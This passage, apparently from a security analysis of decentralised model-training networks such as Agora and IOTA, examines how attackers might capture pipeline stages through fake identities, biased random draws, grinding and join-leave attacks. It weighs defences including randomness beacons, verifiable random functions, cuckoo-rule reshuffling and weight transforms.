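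Contributors competing for those places sent more than 3.3 million join requests from 612 internet addresses, and Pluralis let in only 208 of those addresses during the run. This demand makes it harder for an attacker to take many places quickly, but an attacker can stay while honest peers leave. Peers left 607 times in the five weeks the run was open, or about 17 times a day. If honest peers kept leaving at the same rate per peer, an attacker who took a quarter of the freed places and kept them all would hold 40 of the 60 places after a little over two weeks.

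Agora also has a waiting period that resembles probation. According to Pluralis' *Agora Client*, a newcomer that joins an active run spends 400 steps receiving weights without processing data, then 100 steps processing data without contributing to the weight average. This takes about eight hours at the average speed of the 2026 run. The wait is meant to bring the newcomer's weights up to date, and the newcomer then becomes a full member without any check on its results. It could do harm before then, because its activations and gradients already reach other peers during the last 100 steps.

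In September 2026, Pluralis Research trained a model with 13 billion parameters on the version of Agora without trainers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* calls the run a systems test. Peers now publish signed records of their stage and progress in a central store that Pluralis runs. A signature proves who wrote a record, but not that the peer did the work. Without trainers to time every response, Pluralis has less independent evidence of how much each identity computes.

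IOTA runs on Bittensor, which divides its network into subnets, one for each project. Subnets have traditionally had a fixed number of places, usually 256, and newcomers pay a registration fee in Bittensor's token. A one-off fee has the weakness Maleki and colleagues describe, that it adds little to the cost of a long run. Over 40 days, a $100 fee comes to $2.50 a day, less than a tenth of the cost of the GPU. Full subnets also replace participants with low scores, which pushes participants to keep each identity working. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* calls the system permissionless and directs home users to an application called Training at Home, but does not state a limit on how many machines or accounts one person may use.

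IOTA also pays miners for their work, so requiring computation does less to limit how many identities an attacker can run. An attacker who behaves well while it waits can earn back some or all of what its GPUs cost. A deposit that the operator keeps if it catches the peer cheating would avoid this problem, because a caught attacker would lose the deposit despite its earlier honest work.

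## Who makes the random draw, and how much randomness it needs

Even if an operator limits the number of fake identities, Lemma 3.2 protects a run only if the attacker cannot influence which stages its identities are assigned to. The lemma assumes a random assignment but does not specify who draws it. The draw can fail if it contains too little randomness, if the attacker learns the result before committing to its identities, or if someone manipulates the result. *RANDGENER* (2023) describes how several parties can generate random numbers together. It requires that nobody can predict the result (unpredictability) or manipulate it (bias-resistance), and that no participant can stop the draw (liveness).

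### How many random bits a run uses

There are 128!/(8!)<sup>16</sup>, or about 2<sup>471</sup>, ways to divide 128 peers among 16 stages of eight, so choosing one uniformly takes about 471 random bits. Drawing a stage independently for each peer would take four bits per peer, or 512 in total, and would leave the stages unequal in size. A given stage would get three peers or fewer about 4% of the time.

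An operator can stretch a 256-bit seed with a pseudorandom generator instead of collecting 471 truly random bits. Nobody with feasible computing power can tell such a generator's output from coin tosses. The seed can produce at most 2<sup>256</sup> assignments, so almost all of the 2<sup>471</sup> possible ones never occur. This does not help an attacker who chose its identities without knowing the seed. If such an attacker captured stages noticeably more often than with real coin tosses, anyone could easily tell the generator's output from coin tosses by counting captures, and the generator would be broken.

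A short seed is dangerous, however. If the seed has only 32 bits and the attacker sees the stages of ten of its own identities, it has about 40 bits of information, which is usually enough to find the seed by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities. At a million per second, this takes a little over an hour. The attacker can then predict everything else the operator derives from that seed, including future paths.

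Routing uses more randomness than assignment. A uniform choice among eight replicas takes three bits, so a path through 16 stages takes 48 bits. The 128 microbatches of one update need 6,144 bits, or 768 bytes, and 100,000 updates need 77 megabytes. A laptop can generate that much from one 256-bit seed in about a second.

Weighted routing is less random than uniform routing. If one of eight replicas is twice as fast as the others, each choice has 2.95 bits of entropy instead of three, a negligible loss. But a trainer that always picks the least-loaded replica, as in Agora's 2026 run, may add almost no randomness, because anyone who knows the queues can predict the path.

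### Searching for an identifier that fits

A run can assign peers to 16 stages without a coordinator by hashing each peer's identifier with a public seed and taking the remainder after division by 16. The results look random, but an attacker can do the same calculation before it registers. Identifiers normally come from cryptographic keys, so the attacker can generate keys until it finds ones that lead to the stage it wants, which cryptographers call grinding. It needs about 16 tries per identity, or 128 to put eight identities into one stage, and a laptop can do this in less than a second.

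An operator could make grinding harder by hashing the full list of identifiers into the seed and shuffling all the peers together. Changing one identifier then reshuffles everyone, so the attacker cannot place its identities one by one. However, an attacker who registers last knows the rest of the list and can test whole sets of keys. An attacker with eight of the 128 identities captures a stage in about 0.7% of shuffles, so it needs about 150 tries. Its eight identities fill an entire stage in one shuffle in 89 billion, but a single processor core testing a million shuffles per second would find one in about a day.

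The remedy is to fix the identities before revealing the seed. An operator can announce when registration will close and that the seed will be the random number a named public source publishes ten minutes later. The code library *future-drand* includes an example of this order, a coin toss that commits to a future random value before anyone knows it. Someone still has to enforce the closing time, because the operator could reopen the attack by backdating a late entry. The operator can let peers check for late entries by publishing a hash of the list when registration closes.

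Peers who join later can have their own draws. Each registers its key, waits for the next public value, and gets a stage that depends on both. Agora had fewer than 20 joins a day, so a wait of a few seconds or minutes would do no harm. This prevents attackers from choosing a stage in advance, but not from leaving and rejoining for another draw.

### When the operator draws

The simplest source of randomness is the operator's own computer. If the operator draws a secret seed after fixing the list of peers, nobody else can predict or steer the result. But the peers have to trust that the operator did this.

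IOTA has a central coordinator of this kind, but its documentation does not show that the draw is random. Quinque and colleagues write that the orchestrator assigns each miner a layer at registration, but they give no rule, seed or proof. In Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, a miner's first step is to "register for a run and layer", which does not specify who picks the layer. According to the same page, the same effort can earn different rewards in different layers because the number of miners and the amount of scored work vary. Even miners who don't want to sabotage the run therefore have a reason to influence their placement.

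IOTA could easily make the draw safer, because a new miner has to wait for the next full synchronisation of weights before it starts work. The orchestrator could delay the draw until then and use a seed that did not exist when the miner registered. In Orion-100B, these synchronisations happened about every two hours.

Whether peers should worry about a private draw depends on what else they trust the operator with. An operator that wanted to ruin its own run could do so without rigging the assignment. The more realistic danger is that an insider, or a hacker with access to the assignment service, places accomplices together and leaves no evidence.

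The operator can make its draw checkable with little extra work. Before registration opens, it publishes the hash of a secret number. After registration closes, it combines the secret with a newly published public random value, assigns the stages, and reveals the secret so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The operator cannot manipulate the result unless it can predict the public value, and the producer of that value cannot manipulate the result without knowing the secret. The operator could refuse to reveal the secret if it disliked the result, but everyone would notice.

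### Verifiable random functions

Only the holder of a secret key can compute the output of a verifiable random function, and that output looks random to everyone else. The holder can also produce a proof that lets anyone with the matching public key check the output without learning the secret key. Each input has exactly one valid output, so the holder cannot keep drawing until it gets a result it likes. According to *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), such functions supply the randomness for Algorand, a blockchain, and Ouroboros, a protocol for agreeing on new blocks in a blockchain.

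*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pipelines that run a trained model instead of training one. A central scheduler registers its public key on a blockchain. For each slice of the model, it feeds the function a hash of the user's request, the slice's number and the number of machines that serve the slice. The output determines the order of those machines. The first does the work, and the next k check it.

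This amounts to random routing with a public proof. Each machine declares its own slice when it registers, so assignment is not random and an attacker can put all its machines in one slice.

The draws can be manipulated unless the inputs are fixed, although Wang and colleagues describe them as impossible to manipulate. The scheduler can compute the result for any request in advance. If it colludes with a user, the user can keep rewording the request until the draw selects their accomplices. With eight machines per slice, it takes about 64 tries to get two particular machines in neighbouring slices. In training, the operator could prevent this by using the microbatch's number as the input. The key holder would still know all future paths and could leak them to an attacker, unless each input also included a fresh public value.

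Each peer could also use its own key to draw its stage from a public seed. A peer could not lie about the result, but it could generate keys until one gave it the stage it wanted. Peers would therefore have to register their keys before the seed existed.

### Public beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. One example is drand, run by the League of Entropy, whose members include Cloudflare and the Ethereum Foundation. Its quicknet network, launched in August 2023, publishes a value every three seconds (drand, 2023).

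Garaga's *Drand*, a guide for software developers, explains that drand uses threshold signatures. The n members hold shares of one signing key, and any t of them can jointly sign the current round number. The random value comes from that signature. Each message has only one valid signature, whichever members sign, so the members can fail to produce the value but cannot choose what it is.

The *DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System* (2018) describes a blockchain with a similar beacon and explains how to choose t. If up to f of the n members may be malicious, t must be at least f + 1, or they could compute the value early by themselves. It must also be at most n − f, or they could block a round, and any restart or fallback would then bias the results. With 20 members, up to nine of them malicious, t can be 10 or 11.

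If t members did collude, they could compute all future values but not change them. Knowing the values in advance would be enough for grinding, and outsiders could not detect the collusion. An operator who mixes in its own secret, as described above, removes this danger as long as it is not colluding too.

IOTA runs on Bittensor, which already relies on drand. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that validators encrypt their scores so that others cannot copy them. The scores open automatically once drand publishes the value for a chosen future round, and Bittensor notes that even the person who encrypted the data cannot decrypt it before then. IOTA could use the same beacon to assign layers.

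### Bias from withheld contributions

Participants can also produce a random number themselves, without an operator or an outside beacon. In a commit-and-reveal scheme, each participant publishes the hash of a secret number. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers and combines them. The result is random if at least one participant is honest and everyone reveals. However, the last participant to reveal can calculate the result with and without its own number and, if it prefers the result without it, pretend to have lost its connection.

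Ethereum's RANDAO has the same weakness. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots, and one validator can add a block in each slot. When it does, it signs the epoch number, and the network mixes a hash of the signature into a running random value. Each validator has only one valid signature, so its only choice is whether to contribute or skip its slot. *RANDAO-based RNG* (2024) explains that the value at the end of an epoch selects the validators for the epoch after next, and that validators earlier in the order cannot exploit this choice because they do not know the later signatures.

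An attacker who holds the last k slots of an epoch does know those signatures. It can contribute or skip in each slot, which lets it choose among 2<sup>k</sup> results, as *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) describes. If a single random assignment would let the attacker capture a stage with probability ε, the chance that at least one of 2<sup>k</sup> assignments does so is at most 2<sup>k</sup>ε.

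If an attacker can withhold k contributions, an operator can compensate by replacing ε with ε/2<sup>k</sup> in Lemma 3.2. When the attacker's share is 25%, each of these contributions raises the number of replicas needed per stage by about 5.5.

| Contributions the attacker can withhold | Results to choose from | Limit on a risk that was 1% | Replicas per stage that restore 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
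| 0 | 1 | 1% | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 71 |
| 5 | 32 | 32% | 87 |
| 10 | 1,024 | none | 115 |

Small runs are much more exposed. In the 128-peer run, an attacker with eight identities captures a stage in 0.7% of draws. If all eight can reveal last, the attacker can choose among 256 draws and has an over 80% chance of finding one that gives it a stage. An attacker with 32 identities would normally control a whole stage once in 8,500 draws. If it can withhold 14 contributions, its chance of controlling one rises to about 85%.

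These figures assume that peers who fail to reveal may still join the run. If the operator excludes them and honest peers take their places, the attacker loses an identity for each contribution it withholds. The chance for the attacker with eight identities then falls from over 80% to about 10%, which is still 15 times higher than with an unbiased draw.

It also helps to prevent the attacker from choosing its place in the order. *Commit-Reveal²* proposes a random order of reveals for this purpose. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) gives the probability that an attacker with a share α holds exactly the last t places, which is α<sup>t</sup>(1 − α). Multiplying by 2<sup>t</sup> and adding over all t gives the average number of results that it can choose from, which is

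(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)

if α is below one half. This comes to 1.5 at a share of 25%, 2 at one third and 5.5 at 45%. A random order therefore limits the average increase in risk to 50% against an attacker with a quarter of the contributors.

Penalties can also discourage participants from manipulating the draw. Alpturer and colleagues calculated when withholding is profitable on Ethereum, where a validator that skips a slot loses that slot's reward. Manipulation becomes more attractive if several consecutive slots are worth more together than separately. Stage capture is similar, because an attacker with three of a stage's eight replicas gains control only by adding a fourth. In their models, longer epochs reduce the gains from manipulation, and large enough fines for skipping the last slots make honesty almost as profitable as any other strategy. Fines work less well against a saboteur who is not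 trying to make money.

Other schemes make withholding useless. In *Bicorn*, a protocol by Choi, Arun and colleagues, anyone can recover missing contributions by solving a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time even on many processors. This works even if most participants are dishonest. Participants could also encrypt their contributions to a future drand round, but a run that relies on drand could more simply use drand's value as its seed.

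### Who runs the trainers

Routing uses more random bits than assignment but requires less agreement. All peers have to know who serves which stage, whereas a trainer can draw a path on its own machine and keep it secret. Malicious peers cannot prepare for a path they do not know, but the trainer has to be honest.

Dolatabadi and colleagues avoid the problem by having the owner of the run operate the trainers. By their estimates, 32 trainers cost about $118 a day, or 3% of the cost of the 128 GPU machines. They say volunteer trainers would need authentication, which they leave to future work. Authentication would not show that a trainer draws paths at random.

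A malicious trainer could do a lot of damage without controlling any peers. In the 128-peer run, each of the 32 trainers carries four microbatches per update and could alter them on the way. SENTINEL bans a peer after five violations and relies on the trainers to count them, so a malicious trainer could get all eight replicas of a stage banned with 40 false reports. An attacker with both a trainer and some peers could also send every microbatch the trainer carries through its own peers and skip the checks.

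A public rule could take the choice of path away from volunteer trainers. For example, a hash of the latest beacon value, the microbatch's number and the stage could determine the replica, and peers would reject any microbatch that the rule assigns to another replica. But as soon as the beacon value appears, accomplices could calculate which microbatches they will share. The rule also could not send work to whichever peer is free.

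A verifiable random function with the trainer's own key would hide the path until the trainer showed each peer its proof. The trainer could still abandon a microbatch when it disliked the path, blame a lost connection, and start the next one. It would need about 64 tries to get a chosen pair of accomplices in neighbouring stages. On an unreliable network, an operator cannot treat every abandoned microbatch as fraud, but it can remove trainers that abandon far more microbatches than others do.

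In VeriLLM, each machine signs a short fingerprint of its output, so the scheduler cannot change the output in transit without invalidating the signature. But a signature can reveal who handled the previous stage, and an attacker could use this to direct suspicion at a particular honest peer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scheduler could instead prove that some registered machine signed the data, without naming the machine.

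In the version of Agora without trainers, a public rule for choosing successors would let the next peer detect a dishonest peer that had picked an accomplice. IOTA has also moved to direct connections between peers. Quinque and colleagues had the orchestrator designate the paths, but Orion-100B used a randomised routing algorithm that Macrocosmos developed with contest participants. Such contests, like Macrocosmos' *iota Simulator Competition*, score only speed, so a routing rule could win even if attackers could easily predict its choices.

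The Orion-100B run could not test whether its algorithm resists attackers, because all 48 machines were rented. IOTA's open launch in June 2025, with a 15-billion-parameter model split into five stages, collapsed almost immediately, which Macrocosmos attributes to both overload and attacks. Macrocosmos plans to admit untrusted participants again in later runs, but its report on Orion-100B does not specify who will draw the paths.

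## Whether an attacker can rejoin until it lands where it wants

A fair draw protects a run only if the attacker has to accept the result. Suppose the operator of the 128-peer run draws each newcomer's stage from a public source that nobody can bias, but never moves a peer afterwards. An attacker can join, see which stage it got, leave if it is the wrong one, and come back under a new identity, which is called a join-leave attack. Each attempt reaches the chosen stage with probability 1/16, so each place there takes 16 attempts on average. To match the stage's eight honest replicas, the attacker needs eight places, or about 128 joins.

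The attacker never has more than eight identities in the run at once, which is 6% of all peers. If it had to keep its first eight assignments, it would capture a stage less than 1% of the time. If it can leave and rejoin, making one attempt a minute, it captures a stage of its choice in about two hours.

An attacker that will accept any stage needs fewer joins. Eight random assignments put at least two identities in the same stage 88% of the time, and building on that pair reduces the total to about 100 joins. An attacker with 32 identities will usually have four or five in the same stage after the first draw. It can then withdraw the others and rejoin with them, and two or three such rounds are normally enough.

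The 128 joins equal the number of honest peers because filling d places at p attempts each takes dp joins. *How to Spread Adversarial Nodes?* (Scheideler, 2005) gives the same proportion in a more general model, where white pebbles on a ring are honest peers and black pebbles are the attacker's. The attacker sees the whole ring and may add or remove black pebbles, but each new one lands in a random position. If the other pebbles stay where they are, the attacker can take over any short stretch of the ring after a number of joins proportional to the number of honest peers.

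*Commensal Cuckoo* (Sen and Freedman, 2012) notes that join-leave attacks have succeeded against real distributed hash tables, which are lookup systems spread over many peers. The attack is easier when honest peers leave. *OverChain* (2022), a design for a blockchain-based peer-to-peer network, describes a case in which some honest peers stay while others come and go, and malicious peers keep rejoining until they isolate the honest peers that stayed.

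### Charging for each attempt

An operator can require something of a newcomer at each attempt, such as a long wait, but the requirement has to come before the newcomer learns its stage. Agora's newcomers spend about eight hours catching up before they become full members, but they know their stage from the start because they begin by downloading its weights. If Agora drew stages at random, an attacker that drew 128 places could immediately abandon the 120 it didn't want and wait the eight hours only in the eight it kept.

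Suppose instead that a newcomer must first complete a trial period of checked work, like the one Gorbunov and colleagues propose. If the trial lasts 1% of a 40-day run, it costs about $12 of GPU time, and 128 attempts cost about $1,500. With eight GPUs, the attacker would need about 17 days on average to get the last of its identities into the right stage. A trial of 10% raises the cost to about $15,000 and the time to several months, although an attacker with more GPUs would be faster. Because a newcomer can do real training work only inside a stage, the operator would have to draw a stage twice, once for the trial and once for the permanent place, and the newcomer would have to download two stages.

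A limit on places also helps if others are waiting, because an attacker that leaves has to compete to get back in. Agora received more than 3.3 million join requests for its 60 places, so another applicant would probably have taken any place an attacker gave up.

The protocol in *Unextractable Protocol Models* assigns machines to stages at random and does not tell them which stage they hold. Hiding the stage is a weak defence against capture. Replicas of a stage have the same weights, so an attacker with two identities can compare their weights to see whether they hold the same stage, without knowing which stage it is.

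### Reshuffling everyone

At the end of each epoch, the operator can draw a new stage for every peer, which scatters the attacker's identities again and undoes whatever the attacker has gained. The operator also has to hold newcomers back until the next reshuffle, or the attacker could start collecting places again as soon as an epoch begins. With both measures, each identity gets one draw per epoch whether or not it leaves and returns, so rejoining gains nothing. Newcomers wait half an epoch on average, which is 30 minutes with hourly reshuffles and 12 hours with daily ones.

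Awerbuch and Scheideler (2004) proposed an older alternative that spreads the moves out over time. It is meant to keep honest and malicious peers randomly mixed, as long as arrivals and departures stay below a certain rate. According to Sen and Freedman, it works by forcing peers to rejoin periodically. Scheideler later objected that limited lifetimes keep the network "hyperactive", because peers move even when nobody is joining or leaving.

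A peer that moves to a new stage during training must download that stage's weights and the state of its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The common optimiser Adam stores two running averages per weight, so the peer downloads three four-byte numbers for each weight. A stage with 250 million weights is therefore 3 GB, which takes 120 seconds to download at 200 megabits per second, or 3.3% of the peer's time if it moves every hour. A stage with two billion weights is 24 GB and takes 16 minutes, or about 27% of every hour.

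| Stage size | Connection | One move | Time lost, hourly moves | Time lost, daily moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million parameters (3 GB) | 200 Mb/s | 2 minutes | 3.3% | 0.14% |
| 250 million parameters (3 GB) | 80 Mb/s | 5 minutes | 8.3% | 0.35% |
| 2 billion parameters (24 GB) | 200 Mb/s | 16 minutes | 27% | 1.1% |
| 2 billion parameters (24 GB) | 80 Mb/s | 40 minutes | 67% | 2.8% |

The smaller stage is close to a real case. In Node0, according to Snewin, a single layer's state was 2.4 GB, and some connections were as slow as 80 megabits per second.

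The percentages assume that a peer does nothing else while it downloads. It could keep training its old stage if it had enough memory and bandwidth, but the new stage's weights would change before the download finished. Node0 accepted weights up to five training rounds old. A peer that took longer had to start the download again, and peers shared their state only during the first tenth of each round. Under rules like these, a peer with a slow connection and a large stage might never complete a move.

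A moved peer copies its state from the replicas already there. Ryabinin and colleagues built this into SWARM so that peers could switch stages to balance the load. It works well when one peer moves and the others stay. But in a full reshuffle of the 128-peer run, 15 of every 16 peers change stage on average, and a given stage has a 59% chance of keeping none of its old members. The departing replicas would have to keep serving the old stage's state while they fetched the new one, and many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. It would be better to move one replica per stage at a time, so that the other seven can keep training and supply the state, although this mixes the peers more slowly than a full reshuffle.

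### The cuckoo rule

Awerbuch and Scheideler (2006), in *Towards a scalable and robust DHT*, proposed a partial reshuffle that happens only when somebody joins. Under their cuckoo rule, each peer has a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and the peers in one stretch of the line form a group. For a training run, 16 equal stretches could serve as the stages. The operator handles a newcomer as follows:

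1. It draws a random point for the newcomer and places it there.
2. It finds the small region of the line around that point. With n honest peers in the network, the region is about k/n wide, so it contains about k honest peers, where k is a number that the designer chooses.
3. It moves every peer already in that region to a new random point. These displaced peers do not displace anyone else.

The attacker can still keep the places it wants and rejoin with its other identities. But a newcomer that lands in the target stage may displace the attacker's own peers. Every join at another stage also sends displaced peers, most of them honest, to random stages, which can include the target.

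A rough count shows how far this goes. Let ε be the number of malicious peers divided by the number of honest ones. For every malicious newcomer that lands in the target stage, about k honest and kε malicious displaced peers land there too. The malicious share of the stage therefore tends towards

(1 + kε) / (1 + k + kε),

which is below one half if ε < 1 − 1/k. This is exactly the condition in the theorem that Awerbuch and Scheideler, in *Robust Random Number Generation for Peer-to-Peer Systems*, state for the cuckoo rule. The same count gives ε < 1/2 − 1/k for keeping the malicious share below a third, which is the version that Sen and Freedman quote.

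The theorem also assumes that the attacker rejoins with one identity at a time and that the draws are random. Each group must cover at least (c log n)/n of the line, so it contains at least about c log n peers, where c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Under these conditions, with high probability, every such group keeps an honest majority through any number of rejoins that is polynomial in n.

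An attacker with 25% of the peers has ε = 1/3, so k = 2 already satisfies the inequality, but the margin is thin in a small run. With k = 4, a targeted stage tends towards 37% malicious peers. If that stage has eight replicas, a binomial estimate puts the attacker's chance of holding at least half of them at about a third, compared with 11% after a single fair draw. With k = 8, the malicious share tends towards 31% and the chance of holding at least half the replicas falls to 22%, but each join displaces about 11 peers instead of five.

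Under the cuckoo rule, an attacker can also disrupt training by rejoining repeatedly just to force other peers to move. With k = 4, a thousand joins a day would force about 5,300 moves, or 42 for each of the 128 peers. Moving would take up about 6% of each peer's time with a 3 GB stage and 46% with a 24 GB one. The operator therefore still has to charge for joining, even though the rule keeps the peers mixed.

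Scheideler's own rule, called k-rotation, moves fewer peers. The newcomer takes the place of a random peer, who takes the place of another, and so on until k − 1 peers have moved and the last one gets a new position. With k = 2, an attacker with a few identities can still take over a stretch of the ring. With k = 3 or more, the attacker fails if ε, the ratio of attacking to honest peers, is below 1 − 2/k, and Scheideler proves that this limit is exact. An attacker with 25% of the peers is exactly at the limit for k = 3, so the operator needs k = 4 and must move three peers per join.

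These rules stop working if the attacker can cancel a draw after seeing the result. Awerbuch and Scheideler found this weakness in their first method for drawing numbers among the peers, which let the peer that started a draw make it fail and try again. Their replacement limits the bias, but only if fewer than a sixth of the peers taking part in the draw are malicious. A run that uses a public beacon needs a simpler precaution, which is to carry out the displacements even if the newcomer disappears as soon as it sees its place.

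### How large the groups have to be

The constant c matters a great deal in practice. Sen and Freedman simulated the cuckoo rule against the strongest attack they could find, in which the attacker always rejoins with a peer from the group where its share is lowest. For any reasonable attacker's share of the network, groups needed hundreds of peers to stay less than a third malicious through 100,000 rejoins. Even when only 1% of all peers were malicious, networks of 2,048 peers or more needed groups of 256.

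They traced most of the failures to bad luck. With k = 4, a join should displace about four peers, but in one simulation the number ranged from 0 to 18, because displacing whole regions left the remaining peers in clumps. Sometimes several malicious newcomers also joined the same group before enough displaced peers arrived to dilute them.

Their commensal cuckoo rule removes much of this randomness. A group that accepts a newcomer displaces a fixed number of randomly chosen members, in proportion to its current size. After accepting a newcomer, the group turns others away until at least k − 1 displaced peers have arrived, and each rejected newcomer gets another random group. The next table gives the largest attacker share at which groups of 64 kept an honest majority for 100,000 rejoins in three consecutive simulations.

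| Peers | Groups of 64 | Cuckoo rule | Commensal cuckoo rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 2.9% | 17.6% |
| 8,192 | 128 | 0.4% | 16.6% |

The middle row has as many groups as the example run has stages. Under Lemma 3.2, 16 stages of 64 replicas can tolerate an attacker's share of about 26% in a single draw with a 1% risk. Under the commensal rule, the tolerable share falls to 17.6% because the rule has to withstand persistent rejoining. A real run could probably tolerate a somewhat larger share, since a hundred thousand rejoins is far more than a training run would normally see (Agora had 669 joins). But Sen and Freedman tested no network smaller than 512 peers, and their results give no reason to expect stages of eight to be safe.

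A training run would have to adapt the rule for refusing newcomers, since a stage that has just lost several honest replicas needs new ones quickly. The commensal rule partly allows for this, because a group that is smaller than average displaces fewer members. Sen and Freedman also point out that malicious peers can leave when the system tells them to move, so that no group receives enough displaced peers to accept anyone. They solve this by counting a displaced peer as having arrived even if it never appears.

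RapidChain, a sharded blockchain with 16 committees, requires every node that wants to join or stay to solve a new computational puzzle in each epoch, according to *RapidChain*, Colyer's (2018) blog post about the paper of that name. A reference committee checks the solutions and publishes a list of all active nodes and their committees. Because every node faces the puzzle in the same epoch, the test comes close to Douceur's requirement that separate identities be tested simultaneously. RapidChain then uses a bounded version of the cuckoo rule, which moves only a limited number of members from each committee. A patent titled *Network for Improved Verification Speed with Tamper Resistant Data* claims a similar step, in which a committee that receives a new node moves a random number of its members to random inactive committees.

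RapidChain can safely move so few members because its committees are large. One malicious newcomer changes the malicious share of a 250-member committee by less than half a percentage point, but it changes the share of an eight-replica stage by more than ten points.

### How the risk adds up

Reshuffling ends each capture at the next epoch, but every reshuffle is also a new draw that may produce another capture. Suppose eight of the 128 peers are malicious, which gives a capture in about 0.7% of draws. Over 40 daily reshuffles, the chance of at least one capture is just under a quarter. Hourly reshuffles over the same 40 days give 960 draws, and a capture is almost certain.

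However often the operator reshuffles, the attacker's expected time in control of a stage is about six hours in a 40-day run. Without reshuffling, and with no way to rejoin, the attacker has a 0.7% chance of holding a stage for all 40 days. With hourly reshuffles, it will probably hold one for several separate hours. When 25% of the peers are malicious, the attacker controls an average of 1.7 stages at any time, regardless of the reshuffling schedule, and with hourly reshuffles it captures each of the 16 stages about 100 times during the run.

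Whether an attacker gains more from many short captures than from one long one depends on the attack. Frequent reshuffles hinder slow attacks. In the backdoor experiment of Ersoy and colleagues, the attacker controlled its stage throughout the fine-tuning, whereas an hour at Agora's average speed covers only about 60 training steps. An attack that works at once needs only one successful draw. An attacker with 25% of the peers owns a whole stage in one draw out of 8,500, so over 960 draws it has about an 11% chance of doing so at least once. It could then delete the stage, and the operator would have to restore it from a backup. One trusted replica per stage prevents this loss.

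An operator can allow for the extra draws by enlarging the stages. By the bound that Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, keeping the total risk at 1% against a 25% attacker takes 114 replicas per stage with hourly reshuffles over 40 days, 89 with daily reshuffles, and 60 with a single draw.

A reshuffle removes the attacker's majority but leaves the damage in the weights, and the incoming replicas copy it. Copying can spread the damage faster than training does. Under Agora's partial averaging, a malicious replica could influence about 15% of the other replicas' weights in one hour, whereas a peer that copies its entire state from that replica gets all of its changes at once. If a quarter of the old replicas are malicious and newcomers choose their sources at random, a quarter of the copies come from the attacker.

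In SWARM, the replicas of a stage have identical weights, so a newcomer can ask all of them for a short fingerprint of their state and download only a version that most of them confirm. This works as long as the stage has an honest majority. Agora's replicas drift apart, so exact fingerprints would not match. The newcomer could download several copies and combine them with a robust average, but at 200 megabits per second, three copies of a 3 GB stage would take six minutes instead of two. The operator's trusted replica could supply everyone instead, but at the same speed it would need 14 minutes to send the stage to seven newcomers.

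### The conflict with secrecy

Some operators want no participant ever to hold the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* explains that contributors can share the income from a model only if nobody can copy it and use it without paying. In the example run, a peer that never changes stage sees one sixteenth of the model, and reshuffling lets it see more.

A single identity that draws a random stage each time needs 16 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16), or about 54, draws on average to see all 16 stages. With hourly reshuffles, that takes a little over two days. With daily reshuffles, it takes about 54 days, which is longer than a 40-day run, but the identity will still have seen nearly 15 stages on average by the end of the run. An attacker with 32 of the 128 identities already has at least one identity in 14.5 of the 16 stages on average after one draw.

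Join-leave attacks threaten secrecy even without reshuffling, because an attacker can save each stage's weights before it leaves. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, from Pluralis Research, proposes making copies saved at different times incompatible. At regular intervals, each stage multiplies its output weights by a random invertible matrix, and the next stage multiplies its input weights by the inverse. The two cancel, so the model still computes the same function. Both stages then discard the matrix. A copy of stage 6 won't work with a copy of stage 7 saved an hour later unless the attacker can work out the product of all the matrices used in between.

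Peers in a stage know the latest matrix when they apply it, so an attacker could bridge a single step. The protocol therefore makes anyone who leaves wait two steps before rejoining. In tests on language models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 transforms changed perplexity by less than 0.01. A transform every 30 seconds added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched copies by training it further took at least 60% of the text needed to train the model from scratch.

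The protection is strong against a small attacker. With d replicas per stage and p stages, the paper's estimate of the chance of collecting a matching set within T steps is

(T − 2)(3fd)<sup>p</sup>.

For one identity among 128, 3fd is 3/16. Even with a transform every 30 seconds for 40 days, the estimate is about one in four million.

Against an attacker with 25% of the identities, 3fd is 6, and the formula no longer gives a probability, because it assumes the attacker is far too small to have a peer in every stage at once. A 25% attacker has a peer in every stage after about 16% of draws, so it needs about six reshuffles on average to get a complete set of weights from a single moment, in which all the matrices cancel. If the operator never reshuffles but lets peers rejoin freely, the attacker can rejoin with its duplicate identities until they land in the one or two stages it lacks, which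 takes about 16 joins per stage. Transforms therefore resolve the conflict between reshuffling and secrecy only if something else keeps the attacker's share small.

The transforms also interfere with checks on activations. Each transform changes the coordinates of the activations, so SENTINEL's old running average no longer applies. A trainer could convert its average if it knew the matrix, but the operator would then have to give every trainer this secret matrix, which the protocol requires the two stages to discard.

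## What random placement and routing cost in speed

SWARM, Agora and IOTA all vary the path from one microbatch to the next, but they do it to keep machines busy and survive disconnections. A uniform draw slows training because it ignores which peers are fast, which are close and which stage is short of capacity. Working systems therefore use other rules, but the security calculations assume a uniform draw, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

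What follows about attacks on SWARM is inference from its published algorithms, not the result of an experiment.

### How SWARM chooses a path

For each stage, a SWARM trainer does the following:

1. It looks up the stage's current peers in a distributed hash table.
2. It keeps two numbers for each peer, a moving average of the peer's response times and a running total of the processing time it has assigned to that peer.
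3. It sends the microbatch to the peer with the smallest total, then adds that peer's average response time to the total.
4. When the result arrives, it updates the average, giving the new measurement a weight of 10%.
5. If the peer fails or takes too long, the trainer sends the microbatch to another peer in the stage. It avoids the failed peer until that peer announces itself in the table again, which peers do every few minutes.

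A peer that responds in half the time adds half as much to its total, so it gets twice as many microbatches.

No routing step uses a random number. Routes vary because response times fluctuate and many trainers work independently. If all replicas took the same time, a trainer would cycle through each stage's replicas in a fixed order, and two accomplices at the same position in that order in neighbouring stages would share every microbatch that either handled, as in the fixed grid.

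### What a fast or nearby attacker gains

If m of a stage's d replicas are malicious and respond r times as fast as the others, their share of the traffic is

mr / (mr + d − m).

With two malicious replicas out of eight in a stage and r = 4, the attacker handles 57% of that stage's microbatches instead of 25%. If it has two such replicas in each of two neighbouring stages, it controls both stages for 33% of microbatches instead of 6%.

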